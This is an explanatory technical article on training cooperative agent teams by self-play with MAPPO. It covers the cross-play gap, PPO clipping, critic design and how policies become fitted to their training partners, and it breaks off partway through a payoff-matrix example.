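# Self-play with MAPPO and the implicit partner models it produces

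## What does it mean to train a team by self-play?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several of these programs, called agents, share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Self-play is the usual way to train agents that form a team. The agents all learn together, often as copies of one neural network, and researchers score them playing with one another. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is one of the standard algorithms for this. The agents it produces tend to play well with the partners they trained with, but they have never played with anyone else, and a good part of their skill may be adaptation to those partners.

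### A kitchen with two cooks

In a simple example, two cooks work in a small grid kitchen with a pot, a serving hatch and supplies of onions, tomatoes and plates. A sign shows which soup to make, and the computer picks the soup at random at the start of each episode (one round of play). Only Cook 1 can see the sign, because each cook sees only the squares close by, and only Cook 2 can reach the pot. When the right soup reaches the hatch, both cooks receive 20 points. The task is a simplified variant of the layouts that *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced to test whether agents can cooperate with strangers.

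Each cook follows a policy, a rule that maps what the cook has observed to probabilities over its actions. Here the policy is a neural network. The cook's current view is often not enough to choose a good action. If cook 1 put a plate on the counter as a signal and cook 2 has since turned away, cook 2 can use the signal only if its network has kept some trace of it. The policy therefore depends on the cook's whole history of observations and actions, and researchers often give the network a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next.

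A pair of policies, $\pi^1$ for the first seat and $\pi^2$ for the second, earns an expected return

$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen at step $t$, $a_t$ is the pair of actions the cooks take, and $R$ is the shared reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes early reward count more than late reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, a soup delivered at step 50 adds $20\times0.99^{50}$, or about 12 points, to the return. The expectation averages over which soup is on the sign and over the cooks' choices when their policies are random.

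A task of this kind is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its definition lists the agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, the probabilities with which joint actions lead from one state to the next, what each agent observes in each state, the distribution of starting states, the reward and the discount factor. The agents all receive the same reward, so the cooks never have a conflict of interest. They can still fail to coordinate, because each agent receives its own observations.

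Gessler and colleagues point out that if every episode started in the same state and the effects of actions were never random, an optimal team could follow a memorised script, and each agent would need to know only the time and its own seat. Here the soup is chosen at random for each episode, so cook 2 has to learn the recipe from something cook 1 does.

### Training both cooks at once

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective as

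$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi^1,\pi^2).$$

In self-play, both cooks' policies change during training, so each cook adjusts to a partner that is also adjusting. If cook 2's policy were fixed, the problem would instead be to find cook 1's best response, the policy that gets the highest return with that partner. If self-play settles, it settles on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither cook could raise the return by changing its own policy alone.

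The kitchen has many such pairs. Cook 1 might put a plate on the middle counter for onion soup and leave the counter empty for tomato. A second pair, trained from different random starting weights, might do the reverse and score just as well. Either habit is a convention, a regularity that lets partners coordinate even though another would have worked equally well. Gessler and colleagues found such signals when they replayed episodes of their self-play agents, such as an ingredient placed on the middle counter.

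The two cooks are often copies of one network, an arrangement called parameter sharing. The copies have the same weights but behave differently because each receives its own observations, and neither can read the other's memory. Sharing weights lets the network learn from every seat in each episode. It suits teams whose members have the same abilities, a restriction that Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) note in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Training separate networks side by side also counts as self-play. With shared weights, however, the agent's training partner is an exact copy of it, so any change to the policy changes both cooks in the same update.

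Training may also use information that the agents will lack during play. A simulator contains the text on the sign and the positions of both cooks, and a learning algorithm can use this information while each policy still depends only on its own cook's history. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). MAPPO does this with a value network that takes in more than one agent's observations and is used only during training. CTDE restricts what a cook may know during play, but not whom it plays with.

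Neither cook has a component built for predicting the other. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about conventions: "convention" is a convenient description of what trained agents do, and the agents learn their policies without encoding any convention explicitly. Still, cook 2's policy works only because cook 1 behaves in a certain way, and the information about cook 1 that the policy relies on is an implicit partner model. Such a model can be a fixed partner assumption, which is held in the network's weights and stays the same whoever the partner is, or an online partner estimate, which is held in the network's memory and changes as the agent observes its partner.

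### Why chess is a misleading precedent

Self-play became known through backgammon, chess, Go and poker, where programs that had practised against themselves beat people they had never played. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent, including unfamiliar ones.

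Suppose the first player wins $u(x,y)$ when the strategies are $x$ and $y$, and that $(x^*,y^*)$ is an equilibrium worth $v$. The second player wants $u$ to be small and cannot do better than $y^*$ against $x^*$, so $u(x^*,y)\ge v$ for every other strategy $y$, and an opponent who departs from the equilibrium cannot reduce the first player's winnings. Bard and colleagues explain that equilibria are also interchangeable. If two programs are trained separately, and one learns $x^*$ while its opponent learns $y'$ from a different equilibrium, the game between them is still worth exactly $v$.

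Now let both players receive the same payoff. The equilibrium condition on the second player reads as before, that no change of its own policy would do it any good, but the second player now wants the number to be large. For every replacement partner $\pi^2$,

$$J(\pi^{1*},\pi^2)\le J(\pi^{1*},\pi^{2*}).$$

A policy trained by self-play can at best do as well with a new partner as it did with its training partner, and nothing limits how much worse it can do. For example, one pair of cooks may learn that a plate signals onion soup, while another pair learns that it signals tomato. Neither pair ever makes a mistake, but if the cook who signals in the first pair works with the cook who reads the signal in the second, every soup is wrong.

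*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the contrast with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the AI takes the branch where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human errs and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI takes the branch where it expects both players to get 8, but the human errs again and they get 1, the worst outcome on the tree.

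The contrast between competitive and cooperative self-play needs some qualification. Only an exact equilibrium guarantees the floor, and a trained network approximates one. Lowe and colleagues observe that agents trained competitively can overfit to their opponents' behaviour and fail when the opponents change strategy. In cooperative play, mixed teams of people and self-play agents had done well at Dota and Capture the Flag by 2019. Carroll and colleagues argue that this advantage may have come from the agents' individual ability, with little coordination. That is plausible, but a team's score alone can't show whether it did or whether self-play had also taught the agents to work with people.

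Players in a cooperative equilibrium may play badly even with each other. Bard and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which nobody sends signals or attends to them. No player gains by starting to signal, because the others would ignore it, or by starting to listen, because there is nothing to hear. In the kitchen, cook 2 would guess the soup every time, and the pair could keep playing this way.

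### Scores with partners and with strangers

A team's self-play score is the return of policies that trained together. To see how far that score depends on the partner, researchers repeat the training several times from different random seeds (the numbers that set the initial weights and the other chance events of a run) and then mix the agents. This is cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the cross-play score of two runs, A and B, of a two-player task as

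$$XP(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\tfrac12\left[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right].$$

The superscript denotes the seat. The formula averages two pairings because the seats differ, so run A's signaller with run B's cook is a different team from run B's signaller with run A's cook.

Suppose three training runs of the kitchen task give the following average scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Seat 2 from run A | Seat 2 from run B | Seat 2 from run C |
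|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Seat 1 from run A** | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| **Seat 1 from run B** | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| **Seat 1 from run C** | 140 | 0 | 220 |

The diagonal cells show the scores of teams that trained together, which average $(200+180+220)/3=200$. The other six cells show the scores of agents paired with partners they did not train with, which average $(40+160+60+20+140+0)/6=70$. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference, 130 points, so an agent in this experiment loses about two thirds of its score on average when it changes partners.

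The averages hide differences between pairs of runs. Runs A and C score fairly well together, with a cross-play score of $(160+140)/2=150$, so they have probably learned similar conventions. Run B scores 50 with A and 10 with C. Wolski and colleagues found similar clusters in real cross-play scores and concluded that an experiment needs enough seeds to include every cluster. Run B also appears in four of the six off-diagonal cells, so the six scores are not independent, and one unusual run can lower the whole average. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, proposed an estimator that avoids this problem by having each run contribute exactly one pairing with a partner from another run.

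Self-play and cross-play scores have to be read together, because a small gap between them does not prove good teamwork. Cooks who stand still score zero with every partner, so their gap is also zero. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 implementations before measuring cross-play because the agents were too weak even in self-play.

Teams with more than two players can be mixed in more ways. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) computes cross-play in a three-player card game using teams with one agent from each of three training runs. This is a harder test than combining two copies of one agent with one agent from a different run.

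Cross-play between seeds is also a simple test of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate with an independently trained partner without earlier contact. Researchers hope that an agent able to do this will also cooperate well with people. Agents that cannot work with another run of their own algorithm are unlikely to do better with a person, but success with other runs does not guarantee success with people.

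### The test environments

Four environments supply most of the evidence about MAPPO and its relatives.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hint tokens to tell one another about the colours and ranks of their cards, and try to build five stacks worth at most 25 points in total. There are too few hints to identify every card, so good teams also rely on conventions about what the choice of hint means.

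In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup for 20 points. Some of the five standard layouts are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way. Unlike in the kitchen above, both cooks can see everything in the original version. Researchers still use this version. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) measures cross-play on the same five layouts and pairs agents with 73 people on two of them.

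The multi-agent particle environment (MPE) is a flat world of moving dots. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MPE's cooperative navigation task, in which three agents have 25 steps to cover three landmarks without colliding. The shared reward decreases as the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent increases, so the agents have to work out who goes where.

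*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each allied unit is controlled by its own agent, which sees only what lies within a fixed radius, while the enemy follows a hand-written script. A team's score is the share of battles it wins. Research on SMAC commonly uses parameter sharing and tests agents with the partners they trained with. By that standard, *SMACv2* (2022) counted MAPPO as one of the two state-of-the-art algorithms.

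## How does MAPPO train a team?

MAPPO is a team version of PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. A simple way to improve a policy is to play some episodes, raise the probability of the actions that turned out well, and discard the data. Making many updates on the same data would require fewer episodes, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is designed to allow several updates per batch by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its value when the data was collected.

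*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) applied PPO to teams with a shared reward. The resulting algorithm, MAPPO, trains two networks. The actor, or policy, chooses an agent's actions from that agent's own observations. The critic, or value network, estimates the team's future reward during training from information about the whole team. If the critic receives only the agent's own observations, the algorithm is independent PPO (IPPO), which *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced. "Independent" refers to the critic's input. IPPO agents still train together and are often copies of one network.

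### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with both cooks playing episodes in the kitchen from the previous section, using their current policies. The program records what each cook observed, what it did and with what probability, the state of the kitchen and the reward. Many copies of the environment run in parallel. For SMAC, Yu and colleagues ran 8 copies for 400 steps each, or 3,200 steps per iteration, so a run of 10 million steps took about 3,000 iterations. For Hanabi, they ran 1,000 copies for 100 steps each per iteration and trained for up to 10 billion steps in total.

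The program then estimates how much better each action turned out than the critic expected. This quantity is the advantage. If $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of future reward from state $s_t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the critic's one-step error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic expects 10 points before cook 2 puts an onion in the pot and 12 points afterwards, and no reward arrives in between. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error is $0.99\times12-10=1.88$, so the step went better than expected. Generalised advantage estimation, the method MAPPO uses, adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

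$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With the usual $\lambda=0.95$, an error ten steps later counts about 0.54 times as much as an immediate one. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantage estimate depend more on the critic, which may be wrong, and raising it makes the estimate depend more on the rewards that followed, which are noisy.

If the critic receives the same input for every agent, both cooks get the same advantage at a given step, whichever cook caused the improvement. Their contributions become distinguishable only over many episodes, in which each cook's actions vary while the other's stay similar.

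Next comes the actor update. With $B$ recorded steps and $n$ agents, training maximises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i^{(k)}A_i^{(k)},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i^{(k)},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i^{(k)}\big)+\sigma\,S\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_i^{(k)})\big]\Big],$$

$$\rho_i^{(k)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^{(k)}\mid o_i^{(k)})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_i^{(k)}\mid o_i^{(k)})}.$$

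Here $\theta$ stands for the actor's weights, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the weights that produced the data. At recorded step $i$, agent $k$ observed $o_i^{(k)}$ and took action $a_i^{(k)}$, which has advantage $A_i^{(k)}$. The ratio $\rho$ is the action's probability under $\theta$ divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of that range.

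The second term is a bonus for randomness. $S$ is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is about 0.69 for an even choice between two actions and about 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. The entropy coefficient $\sigma$ sets the size of the bonus. Yu and colleagues used 0.015 in Hanabi. Other research, on making separately trained agents compatible, uses much larger values.

To see what the clipping does, suppose cook 2 saw a plate on the counter and picked up an onion, an action its policy chose with probability 0.40, and that $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The table shows the objective's first term for several new probabilities of that action, with advantages of +5 and −5.

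| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Value used (the smaller) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +5 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| +5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| −5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| −5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −7.5 |

If picking up the onion was a good move, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.48 and then stays at 6, so this sample stops pushing the probability up. If it was a bad move, the objective stops rising once the probability has fallen to 0.32. In the bottom row, the move was bad but its probability rose anyway, which can happen because updates for other situations change the same weights. The unclipped value is now the smaller one, so training still pushes the probability back down.

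Clipping does not strictly limit the ratios, because an update from one sample can push another sample's ratio past the limit. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios above 1.2 with $\epsilon=0.1$ and up to 1.6 with $\epsilon=0.3$.

The critic, whose weights are $\phi$, learns to predict $\hat R_i$, the discounted reward that the team collected from step $i$ onwards. Training minimises

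$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_i^{(k)})-\hat R_i\big)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\phi(s_i^{(k)}),V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_i^{(k)})-\epsilon,V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_i^{(k)})+\epsilon)-\hat R_i\big)^2\Big].$$

The input $s_i^{(k)}$ carries the agent's index because the critic may receive a different version of the state for each agent. The critic's clipping works much like the actor's. If the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 1.0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the sample stops contributing to increases in the prediction once the prediction passes 0.7. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues replaced the squared errors with a Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors.

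The program updates the actor and critic in a few passes over the batch, called epochs. It then discards the batch, and the team plays again with its new policies. MAPPO doesn't store old games, so each batch shows only how the partners currently behave.

### What goes into the critic

Yu and colleagues compared several critic inputs in SMAC. The most general option joins all the agents' observations end to end, which in the kitchen would be both cooks' views. This input grows with the number of agents and omits anything that no agent can see. It worked poorly, particularly on maps with many units.

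A simulator can also supply its own description of the state. SMAC's includes every unit's health and distance from the centre of the map, but it leaves out which agent the critic is evaluating and what that agent can do next. MAPPO did better with this input but still fell short on the harder maps. It did best with an agent-specific state, which adds the agent's own observation to the simulator's description. Removing the duplicated features helped further on a few maps.

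SMAC units can die mid-battle, which gives the critic inputs that are rare in training. Yu and colleagues replaced the input for a dead unit with zeros and the unit's identity number, and both the critic's predictions and the win rates improved.

In Hanabi, the extra information is the player's own hand, which the player cannot see. The critic can use those cards to evaluate a position, while the player still has to rely on hints about them.

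A centralised critic adds nothing when each player already observes the full state. This is the case in the football tasks that Yu and colleagues used and in the original Overcooked, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm in both. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) left MAPPO out of their tests on the original Overcooked for this reason in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. Results on the original Overcooked therefore provide little evidence about what a centralised critic does.

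The critic affects the actor only through the advantages. A trained cook chooses actions using only the actor's weights, its observation and, if it has one, its memory, so deleting the critic after training doesn't change the cook's behaviour. The actor's weights still reflect the critic's influence during training. Whether that influence makes the cooks more dependent on each other is a separate question.

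In theory, the two kinds of critic should lead to similar policies. Sun and colleagues show that a perfectly trained IPPO critic would output the centralised critic's estimate averaged over everything the agent cannot observe, so the two algorithms would have equivalent objectives. Their proof assumes a simpler setting than a Dec-POMDP, and real critics are never perfect. The centralised critic's extra information can make the team's reward easier to predict, but it can also add noise to the actor's updates.

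### How a policy remembers

Many MAPPO policies use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent layer whose output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. This output, the hidden state, is the memory that lets cook 2 use a signal it can no longer see. It resets at the start of each episode. Because the weights stay fixed after training, any estimate of its partner that the policy updates during an episode must be in the hidden state.

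Training a recurrent network involves propagating errors back through earlier time steps. Yu and colleagues cut each episode into chunks of ten steps and started each chunk from the hidden state saved during play. The hidden state can carry information for longer than ten steps, but no single update trains the network to store something for use more than ten steps later.

Many successful MAPPO policies have no memory of earlier observations. On corridor and 6h_vs_8z, two of SMAC's hardest maps, Yu and colleagues used a feed-forward network that received only the current observation. It won 100% of its battles on corridor. Their Hanabi network was also feed-forward. A policy like this can react to what its teammates are doing now, but it can't build up an estimate of them over time, so any assumption it relies on about their habits must be fixed.

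Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without recurrent layers in 37 scenarios to test the value of memory more widely. Memory brought a statistically significant gain in 16 of them, including all 15 scenarios from MPE and SMAX (a version of SMAC), but none from Hanabi or either version of Overcooked. They conclude that the algorithms failed to make good use of the recurrent layers in Hanabi, so the result does not show that memory is useless in that game.

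### Small updates while the partners are changing

MAPPO's scores depended heavily on its settings. Single-agent training commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and made tens of passes, or epochs, over it. Ten epochs with 32 parts make 320 updates. Yu and colleagues recommend leaving the batch whole and using no more than 10 epochs on difficult tasks, or 15 on easy ones. On many of the hard SMAC maps they used 5, which makes five updates before the team plays again. With 15 epochs, MAPPO settled on poor policies on the hard maps, and when they split the batch into four, it solved none of the maps they selected.

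They also advise keeping $\epsilon$ below 0.2. A value of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high and stable final scores, while values of 0.2 and above often did worse. Yet they used 0.2 on 19 of the 22 maps for which they list clipping values.

Yu and colleagues suspect that both findings have to do with partners learning at the same time. An advantage describes how well an action worked with the partners as they behaved at the time. Suppose cook 2 learns from one batch that a plate means onion soup. If cook 1 changes its signal a lot in the same update, that lesson is already out of date. In reinforcement learning, an environment that shifts in this way is called non-stationary. Fewer epochs and tighter clipping keep each cook closer to the behaviour that the other has just learned from.

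Some evidence supports this explanation. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed both kinds of clipping from IPPO, it performed badly on all six SMAC maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for the loss. But clipping also helps an agent that has no partners, so its benefit to IPPO is weak evidence about the role of partners. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$.

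Sun and colleagues provide a better test, because their theory predicts the right amount of clipping depends on team size. MAPPO clips each agent's ratio separately. If two agents each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes 1.44 times as likely, and with ten agents the factor is about 6.2. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that weakens as the agents' combined policy change grows, which suggests using a smaller $\epsilon$ for larger teams. In SMAC, the combined change did grow almost in proportion to the number of agents. Loose clipping at 0.5 or 1.0 made learning stall early, especially with 10 and 27 agents.

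It is hard to say how much clipping matters by itself. Yu and colleagues trained 27 agents with $\epsilon=0.2$, and the agents won 93.8% of battles, but training used only five epochs, which also limits how far the policies can move.

The other recommendations are less specific to teams. A large batch helps up to a point, and rescaling the critic's targets never hurt. Rescaling was essential in MPE's navigation task, where returns run from below −200 to 0. Parameter sharing raised scores sharply on some maps. On MMM2, which has a mixed team of units, MAPPO won 90.6% of battles with shared weights and 13.0% with separate networks. On 1c3s5z, an easier map, the win rates were 100% and 99.1%.

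### The published scores

When Yu and colleagues published their results in 2021, many researchers believed that PPO needed too much data to compete in multi-agent tasks. The strongest methods on the usual benchmarks were forms of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and can reuse old data. In Hanabi, MAPPO matched or beat two of them, SAD and VDN, with the same number of training steps. The scores below are out of 25 and are averaged over at least three training runs.

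| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | SAD | VDN |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.69 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 22.06 | 21.28 |

The centralised critic made almost no difference with two players, but with five, MAPPO scored 2.29 points more than IPPO, so information about the whole team does seem to help in larger groups. In self-play, an implicit partner model was evidently enough. Hanabi requires players to reason about each other's intentions, yet Yu and colleagues point out that MAPPO scored this well without modelling them explicitly.

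In SMAC, Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and IPPO with QMIX, another Q-learning method. On the corridor map, MAPPO won 100% of battles, IPPO 98.4% and QMIX 84.4%. On 6h_vs_8z, the figures were 88.3%, 84.4% and 9.4%. The gap between MAPPO and IPPO was clearest on the map with 27 agents, where MAPPO won 93.8% and IPPO 69.5%. These are medians over six training runs, and on some maps the runs varied widely. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO's median was 84.4% with a standard deviation of 34 points.

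Earlier results had favored IPPO. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported an 80% win rate for IPPO on corridor, compared with 0% for the MAPPO implementation of the time. Differences in critic inputs and training settings between the two papers probably explain most of the reversal. Sun and colleagues later found that the two algorithms performed about equally well on four SMAC maps.

All these scores come from teams that trained together. In Hanabi, the players were copies of one network from one training run. The score of 23.89 therefore measures how well the network plays with itself, and it would be the same however hard the network's conventions were for a stranger to follow. A high SMAC win rate may be even weaker evidence of teamwork. Tessera and colleagues note that, according to earlier research, agents can win many of the original maps with action sequences that ignore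 what they observe.

### MAPPO in recent research

Researchers still use MAPPO as a baseline and as a practical tool. Tessera and colleagues chose it and IPPO for their 2026 audit because both are widely used. *L2M-AID* (2025) combines MAPPO with language-model agents to defend industrial systems against cyberattacks, and discards the critic once training ends. *CoLF* (2026) uses MAPPO in work on robots that carry objects together, and *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) uses both MAPPO and IPPO to simulate the power sector under carbon pricing. According to the carbon-pricing study, IPPO scales better when observations are large, because each agent's critic does not grow with the team. *MA-VLCM* (2026) proposes replacing the critic with a pretrained vision-language model, on the grounds that centralised critics rarely carry over to variations of a task. In *Quantum Frog* (2026), a game in which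 two frogs must get through traffic, both frogs succeeded in 75.0% of games with one car after MAPPO training and in 43.0% after independent Q-learning. The two methods differ in more than the critic, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's contribution. All four MAPPO runs converged to the same policy, a synchronised rush, so separate runs do not always produce different conventions.

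## Why does joint training fit each policy to its partners?

The partner affects every MAPPO update, even though the objective has no term for who the partner is, because the advantages come from episodes that the partner helped to play. Actions that worked well with that partner become more likely, whether or not they would work with anyone else. In self-play, the partner's policy changes in response, and the two policies come to depend on each other.

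### The partner's place in the gradient

At the start of each update, the new policy is still the one that collected the data. All of PPO's ratios equal 1, clipping has no effect, and training follows the ordinary policy gradient. Forkel and colleagues write this gradient out agent by agent. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, cook 2's part is

$$\nabla_{\theta^2}J=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{\tau^2}p(\tau^2)\sum_a\nabla_{\theta^2}\pi^2(a\mid\tau^2)\,Q^2(a\mid\tau^2).$$

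Here $\tau^2$ is everything cook 2 has observed and done up to step $t$, and $p(\tau^2)$ is the probability of that history. $Q^2(a\mid\tau^2)$ is the average return from that point on if cook 2 takes action $a$. Cook 2 does not know the full state $s$ or cook 1's history $\tau^1$, so this value averages over both, and over cook 1's next action $b$:

$$Q^2(a\mid\tau^2)=\sum_{s,\tau^1}p(s,\tau^1\mid\tau^2)\sum_b\pi^1(b\mid\tau^1)\,G(s,\tau^1,\tau^2,b,a).$$

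$G$ is the expected return given all the items in its brackets. The advantage is $Q^2$ minus its average over cook 2's own choices:

$$A^2(a\mid\tau^2)=Q^2(a\mid\tau^2)-\sum_{a'}\pi^2(a'\mid\tau^2)\,Q^2(a'\mid\tau^2).$$

Subtracting the same number from every action's value leaves the gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1. A positive advantage means that an action does better on average than cook 2's usual choice, given cook 1's current policy. Cook 1's policy appears directly in the formula for $Q^2$, and it also affects which histories occur, what they reveal about the state, and what happens later.

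Suppose both soups are equally common, and cook 1 puts out a plate in 90% of onion episodes and 20% of tomato episodes. When cook 2 sees a plate, the soup is onion with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If a correct soup earns 20 points, with no discounting, cooking onion earns 16.4 points on average and cooking tomato earns 3.6. For a cook that has so far chosen each soup half the time, the advantages are +6.4 and −6.4. If the partner has the opposite habit, both advantages change sign, although the rules of the kitchen are the same.

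Each step that MAPPO records contains only one action by the partner, so MAPPO averages over the partner's actions across the batch. A centralised critic provides a better-informed prediction to compare with each outcome. That prediction does not depend on cook 2's current action, so if the critic is accurate, using it does not change the average gradient.

### A fixed partner as part of the environment

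If cook 1's policy never changed, cook 2 would face a single-agent problem. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) shows how to construct this problem. The paper represents the partner as a finite-state controller, a small machine with a memory state $n$ that takes the action $\psi(n)$ and updates $n$ after each observation.

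The learner's problem then has an enlarged state $e=(s,n,o)$, made up of the state of the kitchen, the partner's memory state and the learner's own observation. When the learner takes action $a$, the probability of moving to $e'=(s',n',o')$ is

$$\Pr(e'\mid e,a)=\sum_{o_p'}T\big(s,(\psi(n),a),s'\big)\;O\big(s',(\psi(n),a),(o_p',o')\big)\;\eta(n,o_p',n').$$

$T$ gives the probability of the kitchen's next state, and $O$ gives the probability of the two cooks' observations. $\eta$ gives the probability that the partner's memory moves from $n$ to $n'$ after the partner observes $o_p'$. The partner's habits, $\psi$ and $\eta$, have the same role in this formula as the kitchen's physics. For cook 2, "a plate appears when the soup is onion" is the same kind of regularity as "a soup takes 20 steps to cook". The same description applies to a recurrent policy, with its hidden state in place of $n$.

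The learner cannot observe $n$, so its best response may involve keeping a running estimate of it, such as an estimate of whether cook 1 has read the sign yet. Even a detailed estimate can apply to only one partner, because it tracks what cook 1 has seen but assumes the partner has cook 1's habits.

### When both policies change

The method of You and colleagues improves one agent's controller at a time. It starts from random controllers, looks for a better response for one agent while the others stay fixed, keeps it if the team's return rises, and goes on to the next agent. The search has to stop, because there are finitely many controllers of a given size and each accepted change raises the return. When it stops, every agent is playing a best response to the rest, which is a Nash equilibrium. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes this kind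 of search as hill-climbing. Different starting points can lead to different equilibria, so You and colleagues restart the search many times.

Some self-play with PPO works in a similar way. In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) update one agent while its partner stays frozen at an earlier saved copy, then replace the partner with a newer copy. MAPPO instead updates all the agents at once, in small steps, so the proof for the turn-taking search does not cover it. But if exact gradient training converges to a local maximum of the team's return, no small change to either policy alone can raise that return.

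Sharing weights does not remove this mutual fit. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that when all players use one strategy in a symmetric game with a common payoff, every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no player could do better by switching alone, even to a completely different strategy. The kitchen's two seats differ, but the theorem still applies if one policy plays both seats and seats are assigned at random. However, the theorem concerns local optima among strategies, and a neural network can get stuck at weights where a better strategy is close by but no small change to the weights reaches it.

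One of their examples shows how a pair breaks a symmetry. Two identical taxis each choose between passengers going home and passengers going to work. The pair scores 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they make the same choice. If the taxis choose work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected score is

$$U=1+p+q-2pq,\qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial p}=1-2q.$$

At $p=q=0.5$, the score is 1.5 and neither taxi can improve it alone. If random variation moves $q$ to 0.51, the gradient for $p$ becomes negative. As $p$ falls, the gradient for $q$ becomes positive, and the two policies diverge until one taxi always goes home and the other always goes to work. If $q had moved to 0.49 instead, the roles would have been reversed. Two taxis with the same policy and nothing to distinguish them can't specialize like this, so the best they can do is each toss a coin. Copies of a shared network can usually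 divide the roles, because their observations differ.

### A game with a safe action

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-round game in which two players each choose an action at the same time and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

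Exchanging the labels of actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves every payoff unchanged, so this exchange is a symmetry of the game. Action 3 is safe, since it pays 1 whatever the partner does. Let the partner play the three actions with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$. The values of the agent's actions are

$$Q(1)=2p-2q+r,\qquad Q(2)=-2p+2q+r,\qquad Q(3)=p+q+r=1.$$

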